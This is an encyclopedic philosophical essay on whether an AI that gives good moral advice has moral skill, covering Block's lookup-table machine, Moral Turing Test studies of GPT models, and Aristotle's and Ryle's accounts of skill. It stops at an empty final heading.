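# Lookup-table objections to crediting AI with moral skill

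## What does it mean to credit an AI with moral skill?

A lookup table is a stored list that pairs each input with an output, so a machine using one retrieves its answers instead of working them out. A large enough table could produce conversation that looks intelligent, but many philosophers of mind think there would be no intelligence behind it. The lookup-table objection to crediting AI with moral skill applies the same reasoning to ethics. It holds that no number of right answers to moral questions shows that a system has moral skill, because a table could give the same answers.

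Suppose a man asks two advice systems whether he must keep telling his mother, who has dementia, that her husband is dead. He died four years ago, but every morning she asks where he is. When her son tells her, she grieves as if for the first time, and by lunch she has forgotten. Both systems reply, in the same words, that he need not break the news each morning. They say he can ask what she remembers about his father and stay with her while she talks, but he should not lie if she asks outright whether his father is dead.

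The first system found the question in a file, next to a reply that an experienced counsellor wrote years ago, and printed that reply. The second system had no such file and worked out its advice from the facts in the letter: the mother cannot retain the news, hearing it hurts her each time, no decision of hers depends on it, and her son still owes her honesty when she asks for it directly. The two replies serve the son equally well, but it is less clear whether both systems deserve credit for moral skill. Some readers will think that the skill behind the first reply belongs to the counsellor. Others will think that an adviser who always advises well is a good adviser, however it arrives at the advice.

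### Performance, competence and skill

In February 2026, Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published a paper in *Nature* that gives names to the two sides of this disagreement. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, explains that moral performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Both advice systems perform well, but only the second looks competent. "You can perform well but not understand," says Joshua May, a philosopher in the group. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the danger, which the group calls the facsimile problem, that a model may imitate the surface form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

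The terms "competence" and "performance" come from linguistics. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to Noam Chomsky, for whom competence is a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language and performance is the use of that knowledge in concrete situations. A speaker's performance can fall short of their competence, as when someone tired garbles a sentence despite knowing the grammar. With AI, the usual worry is instead that performance exceeds competence, or that there is no competence at all.

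Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, define moral competence more loosely, as "the ability to act in accordance with moral principles". The counsellor's file would meet that definition if it covered every case, since its replies would accord with the principles whatever produced them. However, Kilov's group measures something more demanding: how well a model identifies the morally relevant features of a case, weighs them and draws them together. From here on, "competence" has the stricter sense that Haas and colleagues gave it.

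Moral skill is an agent's own practical ability to judge and act well, understood as being like a craft or other expertise. Virtue ethicists, who put good character at the center of morality, have long made this comparison. Aristotle wrote that people become just by doing just acts, much as they become builders by building. Virtue ethicists take from this that a good person has learned from practice, can apply that learning in situations no rule covers, and does not do the right thing just by chance. Aristotle also observed that someone can say something grammatical by chance or because another person supplied it, and that neither makes him a grammarian. A grammarian says it from his own knowledge of grammar. Because of the counsellor's file, the same doubt applies to the first advice system. Aristotle thought the comparison was limited, because a craft product can be good whatever its maker's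 motives, but an act is virtuous only if the agent chooses it for its own sake and from a settled character.

### Behaviorism and functionalism

Whether the file can have a skill of its own depends partly on what a mental ability is. Behaviorism, in the sense relevant here, is the view that having a mental ability is just being disposed or able to behave in certain ways. On this view, understanding French is being able to answer questions in French, follow French instructions, laugh at the right points in a French film, and so on for any other situation that might come up. A behaviorist can accept that something in the head makes this possible, but holds that how it does so doesn't affect whether the person understands. So a behaviorist about moral skill must treat the two advice systems alike if their replies would also match in every other case.

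Functionalism defines mental states by their causal relations to inputs, outputs and one another. The belief that it is raining is, roughly, the state that arises from seeing rain or hearing a forecast and that leads someone who wants to stay dry to take an umbrella. Neurons can fill that role, and a functionalist sees no reason in principle why silicon could not. Functionalism differs from behaviorism because it also considers the relations among inner states. Two systems can always produce the same outputs through different internal processes, and a functionalist may then credit one with a belief or a skill but not the other.

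### Good outputs, skill and virtue

People who praise an AI adviser may mean that its outputs are good, that the system is skilled at moral judgment, or that it is virtuous and answerable for what it does. Each claim needs different evidence. A reader can check the quality of a reply without knowing anything about the system that produced it, whereas skill is a property of the system itself. Virtue and responsibility require more than skill, such as motives and concern for other people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* concludes that if moral competence requires evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current language models do not have it.

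The lookup-table objection accepts that an AI's outputs are good but denies that skill follows from them. It need not address virtue or blame. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, made a similar separation for practical reasons. They wanted engineers to build machines that act as if they were moral agents, and they put off the question of whether a machine could be genuinely ethical. They also noted that an autonomous system that causes harm in ignorance may be no more blameworthy than a toaster that catches fire. Moral skill requires more than acting as if moral but less than being a fit target for blame. Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* suggests what this might involve, arguing that robots may someday act *from* ethical principles, on the basis of moral understanding, as well as according to them.

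The question has become practical because people now take moral advice from machines. Language models offer it to millions of users, according to *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026). May gives a more serious example, using AI to decide how to allocate organ transplants. Nobody can test a system in advance on every case it will meet in such a role, so people who rely on it need some reason to expect it to keep performing well. Haas and colleagues argue that competence is likely to be "the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

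Researchers disagree about how much moral skill today's models have. May does not believe that current systems are morally competent, though he allows that future ones might be. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) is more optimistic. In that study, frontier models listed the considerations that a good analysis of a case should cover, and their lists captured 83–89% of the considerations in human-written rubrics. This is strong evidence against the charge that models miss what matters in a case, but it does not settle the dispute with May. The study leaves open, as a deep philosophical question, how performance relates to genuine competence.

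### The Moral Turing Test

The best-known attempt to avoid answering that question adapts Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, which a machine passes if judges who converse with it cannot tell it from a person. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser considered a Moral Turing Test that limits the conversation to morality. They also described a version that relies less on conversation. A judge reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant actions, one performed by a human and the other by a machine, with identifying details removed. The machine fails if the judge identifies it more often than chance allows. They worried that matching humans might be too low a standard and that a machine could fail by behaving better than people do. So in their comparative version, the judge instead says which of the two is more moral, and the machine passes if it does no worse than the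 human.

Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, objected that no Moral Turing Test suffices for an ethical evaluation of an autonomous system, because a test of imitation can reward deception and overlook poor reasoning. They proposed verification instead, arguing that designers should build a system with transparent decision-making that explicitly represents the norms it relies on, so that others can inspect it. The Moral Turing Test still has defenders, including Bohn in *The Moral Turing Test*. Philosophers have raised a similar objection to Turing's original test. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing test as interactive proof*, reports that the conventional view among philosophers is that passing is not sufficient for intelligence, but he notes that people would still be strongly inclined to credit a machine that could pass with intelligence.

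The moral Turing test remained a thought experiment for two decades, until Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran one on GPT-4, since superseded by newer models, in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. They recruited a representative sample of US adults and analyzed the answers of 286 (the abstract gives 299). Each participant read ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or was not wrong, with acts ranging from robbing a passerby at gunpoint for drug money to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. One passage in each pair came from GPT-4 and the other from a student in an introductory philosophy course. The selection favored the humans because the researchers used the best-rated answers from a pool of 68 students but took GPT-4's first answer.

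Participants compared the passages on ten qualities before they learned that a machine had written any of them, and only seven people guessed that one had. They favored GPT-4 on seven of the ten qualities, including virtue, fairness, trustworthiness and intelligence. Their ratings showed no reliable difference in compassion, emotion or bias. The overall preference for GPT-4 was modest, with a median score of −1.4 on a scale from −10 (preferring the computer in all ten pairs) to +10 (always preferring the human). The researchers then revealed that each pair contained one computer-written passage and asked participants to identify it. Four in five were right more than half the time. GPT-4 therefore failed the original test despite passing the comparative one, possibly because its answers seemed too good.

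*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on harder questions than why armed robbery is wrong, and against an expert instead of undergraduates. In the first study, 501 US adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo slightly above those of other people. The second study used 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", the *New York Times* advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and compared Appiah's advice with that of GPT-4o, which newer models have also superseded. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 participants rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's. Only the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

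GPT-4o's training data partly overlaps in time with those columns, so the model may have met some of the dilemmas, and Appiah's answers, before the test. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) pointed this out in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. Their own comparison used 20 dilemmas that the column ran after GPT-4's release, so GPT-4 could not have memorized the published answers. They also recruited more qualified judges, inviting 18 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics alongside 100 people recruited online and 69 MBA students. Raters who scored one piece of advice at a time found GPT-4's as useful as Appiah's. When others had to choose between the two without knowing the sources, they chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them for that figure to mean much. GPT-4 was also given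 one of Appiah's replies as a model of style, which accounts for some of its polish.

All these experiments measure how good people think the advice is, which can differ from how good it is. GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah did, which may explain part of its lead. A published reply to Aharoni's group argues for the claim in its title, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*. People also agreed less with judgments they believed a machine had written, whoever the real author was, in experiments with older GPT-3.5 models reported in *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026). In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "wrongheaded" to trust the average verdict of casual crowd workers over an answer Appiah had thought about at length.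 Highly rated advice can also hide systematic faults. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which models favored inaction over action even more strongly than people do, and showed a yes–no bias that people lack.

Better raters would fix some of these problems, but they still couldn't distinguish skill from performance, because they see only the text. Even perfect raters would give the two replies to the man with the ailing mother the same score.

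### Why philosophers grant perfect behavior

Philosophers who discuss the lookup-table objection usually suppose a system that is behaviorally flawless, meaning that it gives the right output in every actual and possible situation of the relevant kind. No current AI meets this standard. Haas and colleagues cite a case in which models gave different, sometimes directly opposite, answers to identical questions when the format changed from multiple choice to a brief open-ended reply. Testing could not establish that a system was flawless, because testers can sample only finitely many situations. Calling a system flawless also assumes that each situation has a right answer, or at least a range of acceptable ones, which is contentious where cultures differ.

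Assuming faultless outputs keeps the discussion on whether a system's inner workings matter to its moral skill. If the system makes mistakes, a skeptic can point to them, and a defender can promise that the next version will do better, without either addressing that question. Once both sides agree that the outputs are faultless, any remaining doubt about the system's skill has to concern how it produces them. The assumption also gives the defender the best possible behavioral record. If there is still a good reason to deny that the system has skill, then no record of good behavior can prove skill on its own. Ned Block tried to give such a reason in the case of intelligence in 1981, when he imagined a machine that converses sensibly by searching a store of conversations.

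## How does Block's machine separate good answers from intelligence?

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argued that two systems could match in everything they do and would do in other circumstances, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all because they process information differently. He used "psychologism" for the view that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

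### The view Block set out to refute

Block improved behaviorism about intelligence before arguing against it. The crudest version defines intelligence as passing Turing's test, so whether a machine counts as intelligent depends on the judge. A judge might reject an intelligent machine because of its machine-like style, or accept a mindless one. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist in the 1960s by scanning for key words, so a sentence containing "father" might bring the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. In a later textbook chapter, *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block reports that five of ten judges took a version of ELIZA for a person at a 1991 contest in Boston, where he was a referee.

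Block therefore removed the judge. He granted the behaviorist that someone could define a "sensible" reply without using mental terms. Intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, could then be defined as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of verbal stimuli, "whatever they may be". Block named this the neo-Turing Test conception. It requires a system to be able to handle even the questions that nobody thinks of asking.

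Block deliberately wrote "capacity" where behaviorists usually write "disposition". A disposition is, roughly, a list of conditionals of the form "if input *i* occurs, the system gives output *o*". The conditionals for a capacity also include internal states, so they have the form "if input *i* occurs while the system is in state *s*, it gives output *o*". A paralyzed woman and a prisoner pretending to be stupid have no disposition to answer questions, but both have the capacity, because she would answer if her muscles worked and he would answer if he wanted to. A strict behaviorist might not want to mention internal states, but Block allowed it because he meant to show that even this improved behaviorism fails.

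By 1981 most philosophers thought that three older objections had refuted behaviorism about pain, belief and desire. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach pointed out that what a mental state leads someone to do depends on their other mental states. A man who wants an ice cream cone will reach for the one in front of him only if he knows what it is, and even then he might not if taking it would leave him owing a favor. Hilary Putnam imagined perfect actors, some who feel pain but never show it and others who show every sign of pain without feeling any. Paralyzed people and brains in vats can be in pain without any tendency to behave as if they were.

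Block noticed that these objections barely weaken behaviorism about intelligence. They show that an intelligent being may not be disposed to act intelligently, which a behaviorist can accommodate by defining intelligence as a capacity instead of a disposition. But they don't show that something could have the capacity to respond sensibly while lacking intelligence. People can fake pain, but it is hard to see how someone with no intelligence could fake intelligence in any conversation whatever, since faking it that well would seem to require intelligence. A behaviorist could therefore abandon the behaviorist account of pain and still hold that faultless conversational ability guarantees intelligence.

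### A machine that searches stored conversations

Block's counterexample is a machine that converses with a judge by teletype for an hour. People can type only so many characters in an hour, so two parties could have only finitely many conversations. A large team of clever programmers lists them all, keeps those in which the second party's contributions make sense, and stores them in the machine. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues this way until the hour is up.

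In a variant that is easier to picture, the stored conversations form a tree. The programmers write one reply to every possible opening remark, then one reply to everything the judge might type next, and so on down each branch. Block suggested that they imitate a specific person whose nephew has brought her to a teletype to answer questions. He called her Aunt Bertha in 1981 and Aunt Bubbles in the later chapter. The first two replies in this fragment of a tree are Block's own, and the others continue in the same style.

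| What the judge has typed so far | Stored reply |
|---|---|
| Explain general relativity. | Ask my nephew, he's the professor. |
| Explain general relativity. → xyxyxyxyxyxyxy! | My nephew warned me that you might type some weird messages. |
| Explain general relativity. → Do you understand his work? | Not a word of it. |
| Explain general relativity. → Do you understand his work? → Then how do you know he's any good? | They gave him an office with a window. |
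| Do you have a garden? | Just tomatoes. |
| Do you have a garden? → Do you understand his work? | Whose work, dear? |

The machine finds the judge's remarks in the left column and prints the reply beside them. It matches the whole conversation, not just the latest remark, so it answers "Do you understand his work?" differently on the two branches. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, considers a judge who says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. The table has one branch for Pradeep, another for Fred and another for Michio, each with the right name already written into the later replies, so the machine can give the name without saving and fetching it as an ordinary program would.

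If the judge could make only three different remarks at each turn, the programmers would have to write 3 replies for the first turn, 9 for the second and 27 for the third. A table of replies for an hour of ordinary English would be too big to exist, as Block granted. But he replied that behaviorists were giving an account of the concept of intelligence, so a counterexample only has to be free of contradiction.

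Two simpler objections also fail. The first is that the machine would not know the latest news, but neither would an intelligent castaway, and the programmers could choose to imitate one. The second is that the machine would run out of replies when the hour ended. Block answered that the programmers could prepare for a test of any fixed length, and that people tire and die too. A critic might reply that people with unlimited memory and motivation could in principle go on forever, whereas the machine could not. Block thought this was probably true, but a behaviorist cannot use it, because describing what such people could do requires separating the mechanisms of thought from those of memory and motivation, and so referring to the inner workings of the mind.

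Block also extended the example from talk to action. He imagined Martians whose eyes work like movie cameras, sending the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Such eyes would be no reason to deny that the Martians were intelligent. There are only finitely many dot pictures of a given size, so only finitely many sequences of them can occur in a given time, and the same could hold for the other senses and for movements. In principle, programmers could therefore list every course of experience a robot might have and store a suitable movement for each. The robot would act as intelligently as a person in every possible situation, but Block thought it would have no more intelligence than the conversational machine.

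### The argument step by step

Block's verdict on the conversational machine was that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". His argument runs as follows.

1. If the neo-Turing Test conception is correct, anything with the capacity to respond sensibly to every sequence of verbal stimuli is intelligent.
2. A machine that only searches a complete store of sensible conversations is possible, and it would have that capacity.
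3. Such a machine would not be intelligent.
4. Therefore, the neo-Turing Test conception is false.
5. An intelligent being could have the same behavioral capacities as such a machine.
6. If so, the being would be intelligent and the machine would not, because they process information differently.
7. Therefore, whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

The first four steps refute the behaviorist, and the last three establish psychologism. Block admitted that he had not quite proved the fifth step, since a machine that replies sensibly might not reply exactly as any real person would. He did not think this mattered, because the programmers could use a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out what she would say.

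The argument depends mostly on its third step, which few philosophers reject. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, report a consensus that such a system would not qualify as intelligent. Stephen White independently devised the same machine in 1982, and Frank Jackson named it "Blockhead" in 1993. Block points out in the later chapter that the example also counts against philosophers such as Donald Davidson, who reject behaviorism but hold that there can be no mental difference without a behavioral one.

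Block's machine counts less against Turing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Turing claimed only that a machine's ability to converse with us would be good grounds for thinking it intelligent. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science attributes a stronger view to him, that doing well in the test is sufficient for thinking, but notes that he did not regard it as necessary and so was not defining thought. Block accepted that performance is evidence of competence. Someone who accepts his argument can still infer from a machine's good answers that it is probably intelligent, but cannot hold that the answers guarantee it.

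### Martians and programmers

To show that psychologism isn't a prejudice in favor of human brains, Block imagined Martians who behave just as humans do. The two species trade, enjoy each other's movies and write for each other's journals. Then their psychologists discover that human and Martian minds work quite differently, as if their designers had made different engineering choices. For example, one species might reason directly with sentences of its natural language, while the other first translates them into an artificial language in which the logic is easier to follow. Block thought it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians were not intelligent.

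Block's view rules out at least one way of producing sensible behavior as intelligent, but it doesn't require any particular one. Many kinds of processing might be intelligent, including some that nobody has thought of. Someone who denies that the lookup table is intelligent can therefore credit another machine with intelligence without first showing that it thinks as people do.

Block held that if engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it then showed would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is its own even though its parents did much to produce it. The searching machine is different because its programmers thought of every remark it makes. If it makes a good pun, they can say that Jones, one of the programmers, came up with it and is very clever.

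### Borrowed answers and poor processing

Block compared his machine to a two-way radio. A radio with an intelligent person at the other end gives sensible replies to anything said into it, but nobody credits the radio with intelligence. The comparison is imperfect because the person has to hear each question before answering, whereas the programmers finished their work before the judge typed anything. Block concluded that the machine has a capacity to respond that the radio lacks, although both only pass on somebody else's intelligence.

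McDermott doubts that the delay makes such a difference. He imagines a vast troupe of actors who record replies to everything the judge might type next, then to everything the judge might type in the next two turns, and so on until they have recorded the whole tree in advance. At first the judge is plainly talking to the actors, and McDermott sees no point at which that stops being true. He concludes that a table written by people should not count as a contestant in the Turing test, because the judge would be talking to the people who wrote it.

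If McDermott is right, the machine's good answers are evidence about its authors, and may not be evidence about whether a table could be intelligent. Block's example of a chess player raises the same issue. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, moving first against one and second against the other. He does brilliantly against both by copying each grandmaster's moves into the other game, so they are really playing each other. He found the trick in a comic book. His moves are excellent, but they are no evidence of his own intelligence. Similarly, someone with a photographic memory who knows no Chinese could hold a clever conversation in it by memorizing replies that other people had prepared.

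According to Block, the machine is unintelligent because its processing is of the most elementary kind. In a footnote, he warned readers against the conclusion these examples suggest, that it is unintelligent because its answers are borrowed. He imagined the same machine coming into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers or actors supplying its replies, and said that it would be "just as unintelligent". It would still only match what the judge typed against its store and print what came next.

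A speaker can also borrow every thought she expresses and still process it intelligently. A court interpreter conveys only the witness's thoughts, but she has to understand the testimony to translate it well. A listener could not tell from her words alone whether she had understood it or memorized a translation the night before. If borrowing were the only problem with the table, its defender could imagine one that arose by accident, without authors, and claim that its replies belonged to the machine. That defense fails if Block is right that the accidental table is unintelligent.

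In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, a 2008 essay about consciousness, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a giant lookup table of a brain's inputs and outputs is so improbable that we should ask where it came from. This is good advice for anyone who meets an apparent lookup table, since its contents almost certainly came from something that could think. But it does not affect the argument in Block's footnote, which requires only that such a table could arise by accident.

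McDermott also proposes that the table could be made automatically, rather than by authors or by accident. Suppose cognitive scientists had written a program that correctly modeled a human mind, leaving conscious experience aside. Another program could convert it into a table of everything it would say in an hour. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the original program with beliefs should credit the table with them too, because the table is only an "optimized" version of that program. He thinks people dismiss the table too quickly because they look at the simple lookup procedure and ignore the enormous structure it searches.

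This makes it harder to call the whole table trivial, but the conversion may have removed what made the program intelligent. Someone could use a calculator to print a poster showing every product up to 100 × 100. The poster's answers would be as good as the calculator's, but the poster does not multiply. McDermott's table likewise contains the results of thinking done while the procedure was making it. The table's origin does not settle the point in dispute, which is whether it does any more thinking when the judge types a question.

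### Did Block redefine intelligence?

People normally judge whether something is intelligent by what it can do, so a critic may complain that Block has only redefined the word by adding a condition about what goes on inside. Block answered that the ordinary concept already allows for misleading performances. Anyone who learns how Jones chose his moves will stop calling him a chess genius, although the moves are as good as before. They will have corrected a mistake about Jones without changing what they mean by "genius".

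Block added a point from Putnam about natural kinds, such as gold or tigers. A lump of metal can pass all the everyday tests for gold and still not be gold, because its inner nature differs from that of the stuff people have been calling gold. This point fits less well with the rest of Block's view. If humans and Martians can both be intelligent while sharing no single kind of processing, intelligence does not seem to have one inner nature as gold does. Block can answer the critic with the example of Jones alone, without assuming that intelligence is a natural kind.

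The critic could then ask what is so special about intelligence, since the machine might lack it but have "shmintelligence", a quality that humans lack and that is defined by the machine's own sort of processing. Block replied that he objected to the particular way the machine produces its answers, which he thought too simple to count as intelligent in anyone. He had never objected to the machine merely for being different from us, as the Martians are too.

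Another critic asks what Block would say if scientists discovered that people also work by searching stored conversations. Block was not sure, but he considered a theory on which "intelligence" refers to whatever processing humans actually have. On that theory, such a discovery would force him to admit that his machine was intelligent. He compared the question to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" The atheist can agree that God would then exist without believing that God exists. Likewise, Block could accept that his machine would be intelligent if people worked as it does without conceding that it is intelligent, because he was confident that people don't work that way. Nobody recorded a reader's objections to his article long ago and placed them in the reader's brain, and experiments in cognitive psychology are strong evidence against the idea that people search stored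 conversations.

In another footnote, Block leaned toward a firmer answer. Moses might turn out to have been a fig merchant who told tall tales about himself, but not a brick, because a brick falls too far short of what people mean by "Moses". Block thought string-searchers fall short of what people mean by "intelligent" in the same way. This implies that if people were string-searchers, they would not be intelligent. Many readers will find that harder to accept than the answer in his main text, but neither answer gives the critic a reason to think the machine is intelligent as things are.

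### Ben-Yami's behaviorist reply

Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees with Block that the machine has no intelligence, but for a different reason. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), he argued that the fault lies in its linguistic behavior, not its internal processes, so Block's example supports a form of behaviorism. He told Marshall in *Turing Tests, Chinese Rooms, Sherlock Holmes, Wittgensteinian Vagueness and Descartes* that we know the machine is unintelligent because it can only reproduce answers it was given in advance. If the programmers had given it stupid answers, it would have answered stupidly. On this view, the machine fools the judge only because the judge does not know enough about its linguistic capacities.

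Ben-Yami is right that one could discover the machine's limitation without examining its mechanism, for instance by watching the programmers prepare the answers. But this is a strange behavioral limitation, because the machine has a sensible reply to everything the judge could type within the hour, so no question would reveal it. To make the machine answer stupidly, someone would have to change its insides by replacing its store. A surgeon who interfered with a person's brain might also make that person answer stupidly, but this wouldn't show that the person had lacked intelligence before the operation.

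Block's accidental table makes the difficulty worse because nobody gave it answers in advance, so Ben-Yami's explanation does not apply to it as it stands. He could say that the table is unintelligent because it only reproduces what it already stores, but that describes how it works. If he instead refused to call it unintelligent, he would have to explain why an identical machine lacks intelligence when programmers wrote its tape.

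Ben-Yami can offer some reply, because he is not a traditional behaviorist. He holds that the criteria for what someone thinks or wants must be public or able to become public, and that they include more than behavior. A machine's history could meet that condition, and perhaps its mechanism could too, if anyone were free to open the machine and look. But if Ben-Yami counted the mechanism, he would concede most of what Block wanted to prove.

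### The missing "richness"

Block said that his machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, but admitted that he could say little about what this richness is. He guessed that it might have to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving. He did not think he needed a full account, just as a critic need not explain what life is to reject a definition that counts paper clips as alive.

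That is a fair defense of his argument against behaviorism, which needs only one clear case of sensible behavior without intelligence, but it helps less with unclear cases. Block described a hybrid machine with a fairly small number of stored trees and a bag of tricks like ELIZA's, which might converse about as well as most people do. He also doubted that all unintelligent systems capable of passing the Turing test would share any one interesting kind of processing, so an engineer could not prove a system intelligent just by showing that it was not a lookup table. A program that saved Pradeep's name and fetched it on request would do slightly more than the table does, but Block gave no way of telling how much more it would have to do to count as intelligent.

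## Is reliable success enough for skill?

Block's argument was about intelligence, so someone could accept it and still call his machine skilled. Skill seems to depend more on results than intelligence does. A surgeon who thinks hard but keeps losing patients to simple mistakes isn't skilled. A man who is slow at everything else can still be a superb fisherman. Stanley and Williamson (2017), in *Skill*, mention a dog called Pip who knows when to leap to catch a Frisbee, and we can admire the catch without thinking Pip clever. If skill were just reliable success, a lookup table that always gave good moral advice would have moral skill, even if it had no thoughts.

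Most theories of skill require more than success, for example that the agent corrects its own mistakes. Such a condition can be read as describing either what the agent does or how the agent comes to do it. A complete table meets any condition that concerns behavior alone, since it can contain an apology and a better answer as easily as any other reply. Whether a theory counts the table as skilled therefore depends largely on how much the theory requires of the agent's inner workings.

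### Aristotle's grammarian

Aristotle used the example of the grammarian, in the second book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, to answer a puzzle. If people become just by doing just acts, someone who does such acts would seem to be just already. Aristotle replied that a person who doesn't know grammar can still produce a correct sentence, "either by chance or at the suggestion of another" (quoted in Eudaimonia's online commentary, *Book 2 / Chapter 4*).

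A table that programmers wrote resembles someone who speaks at another's suggestion, except that all the suggestions came in advance. Neither of Aristotle's two ways of falling short, chance and another's suggestion, describes Block's accidental table well. Nobody suggested its replies, and although chance filled the table, chance doesn't decide which reply it gives to a question. But it still isn't a grammarian unless storing the right sentences amounts to knowing grammar.

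The same passage also partly supports the table's defender. Of the conditions Aristotle set for a virtuous act, only knowledge matters to a craft, and a good shoe is good whoever made it. A letter of advice is arguably a product like the shoe, so the table's letter can be as good as a counsellor's. But Aristotle still expected the craftsman to have knowledge, so a good letter can't prove that its source has the craft.

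Pavese, in *The Epistemology of Skills*, explains that for Aristotle, a person with mere experience can tell that a certain remedy will help a certain patient, but a doctor also knows what kinds of patient it helps, and why. Because doctors understand health, they also understand disease, and could use the same craft to do harm. Aristotle concluded that a craft is a power to produce opposites. He also thought that deliberate errors count less against a craftsman's skill than unintended ones, but more against a person's virtue. For example, a chess master can lose on purpose to cheer up a child and still be a master, but someone who is cruel on purpose isn't kind.

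If moral skill is like a craft, an adviser who has stopped caring about people might still have it. The lookup table would not count even as a skilled but callous adviser, because it does not understand what makes its advice good. It therefore has no understanding that it could use to give bad advice deliberately.

### Ryle's seal and marksman

Two examples in Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) seem to count against crediting a lookup table with skill. A clock in good order keeps time and a well-drilled circus seal never fumbles a trick, but people call only whoever regulated the clock or drilled the seal intelligent. Ryle held that an intelligent agent applies standards as well as meeting them, by watching for lapses, building on successes and learning from other people's examples. He imagined two boys who give the same correct answer to a multiplication problem, one by rote while thinking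 about cricket and the other by working it out. Drill can produce the rote answer, and it can teach a recruit to slope arms, but a soldier who has to read maps needs training, which develops his own judgment. A skilled agent's performances change in light of earlier ones, whereas a habit repeats the same performance.

Block could agree with all of this, but Ryle refused to explain the difference by anything hidden inside the agent. When a clown trips on purpose, the audience applauds the fall as an exercise of skill, not a fall plus a secret act of planning. A skill is a disposition. Some dispositions are simple, like the brittleness of glass, which is just a matter of breaking when struck. Others take indefinitely many forms. Jane Austen had to show the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice* acting, speaking, thinking and feeling in many different situations to convey her particular pride, because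 no single reaction summed it up.

Skill is a disposition that shows itself in many ways, and Ryle described how to test for it. Suppose a soldier hits the bull's-eye. To learn whether he was lucky, an observer should check whether he can hit it again when the wind strengthens or the target moves, whether his misses get closer, and whether he gives his neighbor sound advice. No single sign is decisive, but a modest number of them together usually settles the question beyond reasonable doubt. Ryle insisted that this is an inquiry into the soldier's abilities and tendencies, not into causes.

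Block's machine is a hard case for Ryle because it passes these tests while working almost by rote. The clock does only one thing, but the machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge types. If the judge points out a mistake, the machine admits it and avoids repeating it for the rest of the conversation. It can advise a beginner or find the flaw in a rival's argument. Block's robot could also allow for the wind when shooting, and every statement about what the marksman could and would do is also true of the robot. Block noted that Ryle meant his dispositions to be "pure", in the sense that brittleness is simply the fact of breaking easily, not a cause of breaking. If skill is a pure disposition, the machine has it.

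Ryle could answer that the machine satisfies standards without applying them. But the machine behaves just as someone who applies them would, so he would have to say what else applying them involves. He suggests an answer when he writes that what separates sensible operations from silly ones is "not their parentage but their procedure". If a procedure includes how the agent arrives at a reply, then searching a list is the wrong procedure, and the machine has no skill. That answer would commit Ryle to the kind of inquiry into inner workings that he wanted to avoid.

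Bäckström and Gustafsson (2017), in *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance*, argue that Ryle was never the sort of behaviorist that Block's machine threatens. On their reading, Ryle placed skill and habit in different categories, so different questions make sense about each. If a clown falls skillfully, it makes sense to ask how he learned to do it and who taught him. A prodigy might answer that he could do it the first time he tried, but the question still applies to him, just as "How many moons does this planet have?" applies to a planet with none. If someone blinks from habit, it makes sense to ask when the habit began, but not who helped them blink with better judgment.

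Bäckström and Gustafsson add that an agent whose state already determined its response to the situation would seem to have no need of judgment. This describes the lookup table well. Ryle had argued that accepting maxims is never enough for intelligent action, because a maxim is too general to fit every detail of a case, so applying it takes good sense. The table contains no maxims. It has a separate entry for each situation in full detail, so finding the answer to a question takes no good sense. The people who wrote the table exercised any good sense involved before the conversation began.

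This is a better reason to deny the table skill than its resemblance to a seal, but a determined defender could reply that questions about learning do apply to the table and that, as with the prodigy, the answer is that it never had to learn. Bäckström and Gustafsson accept that their account is circular, since it explains skill through learning, and the relevant sort of learning through judgment and intelligence. They think philosophers should expect such circularity when concepts are equally basic. But the account provides no independent test for someone who doubts that the table lacks judgment.

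### Skill as knowledge that guides action

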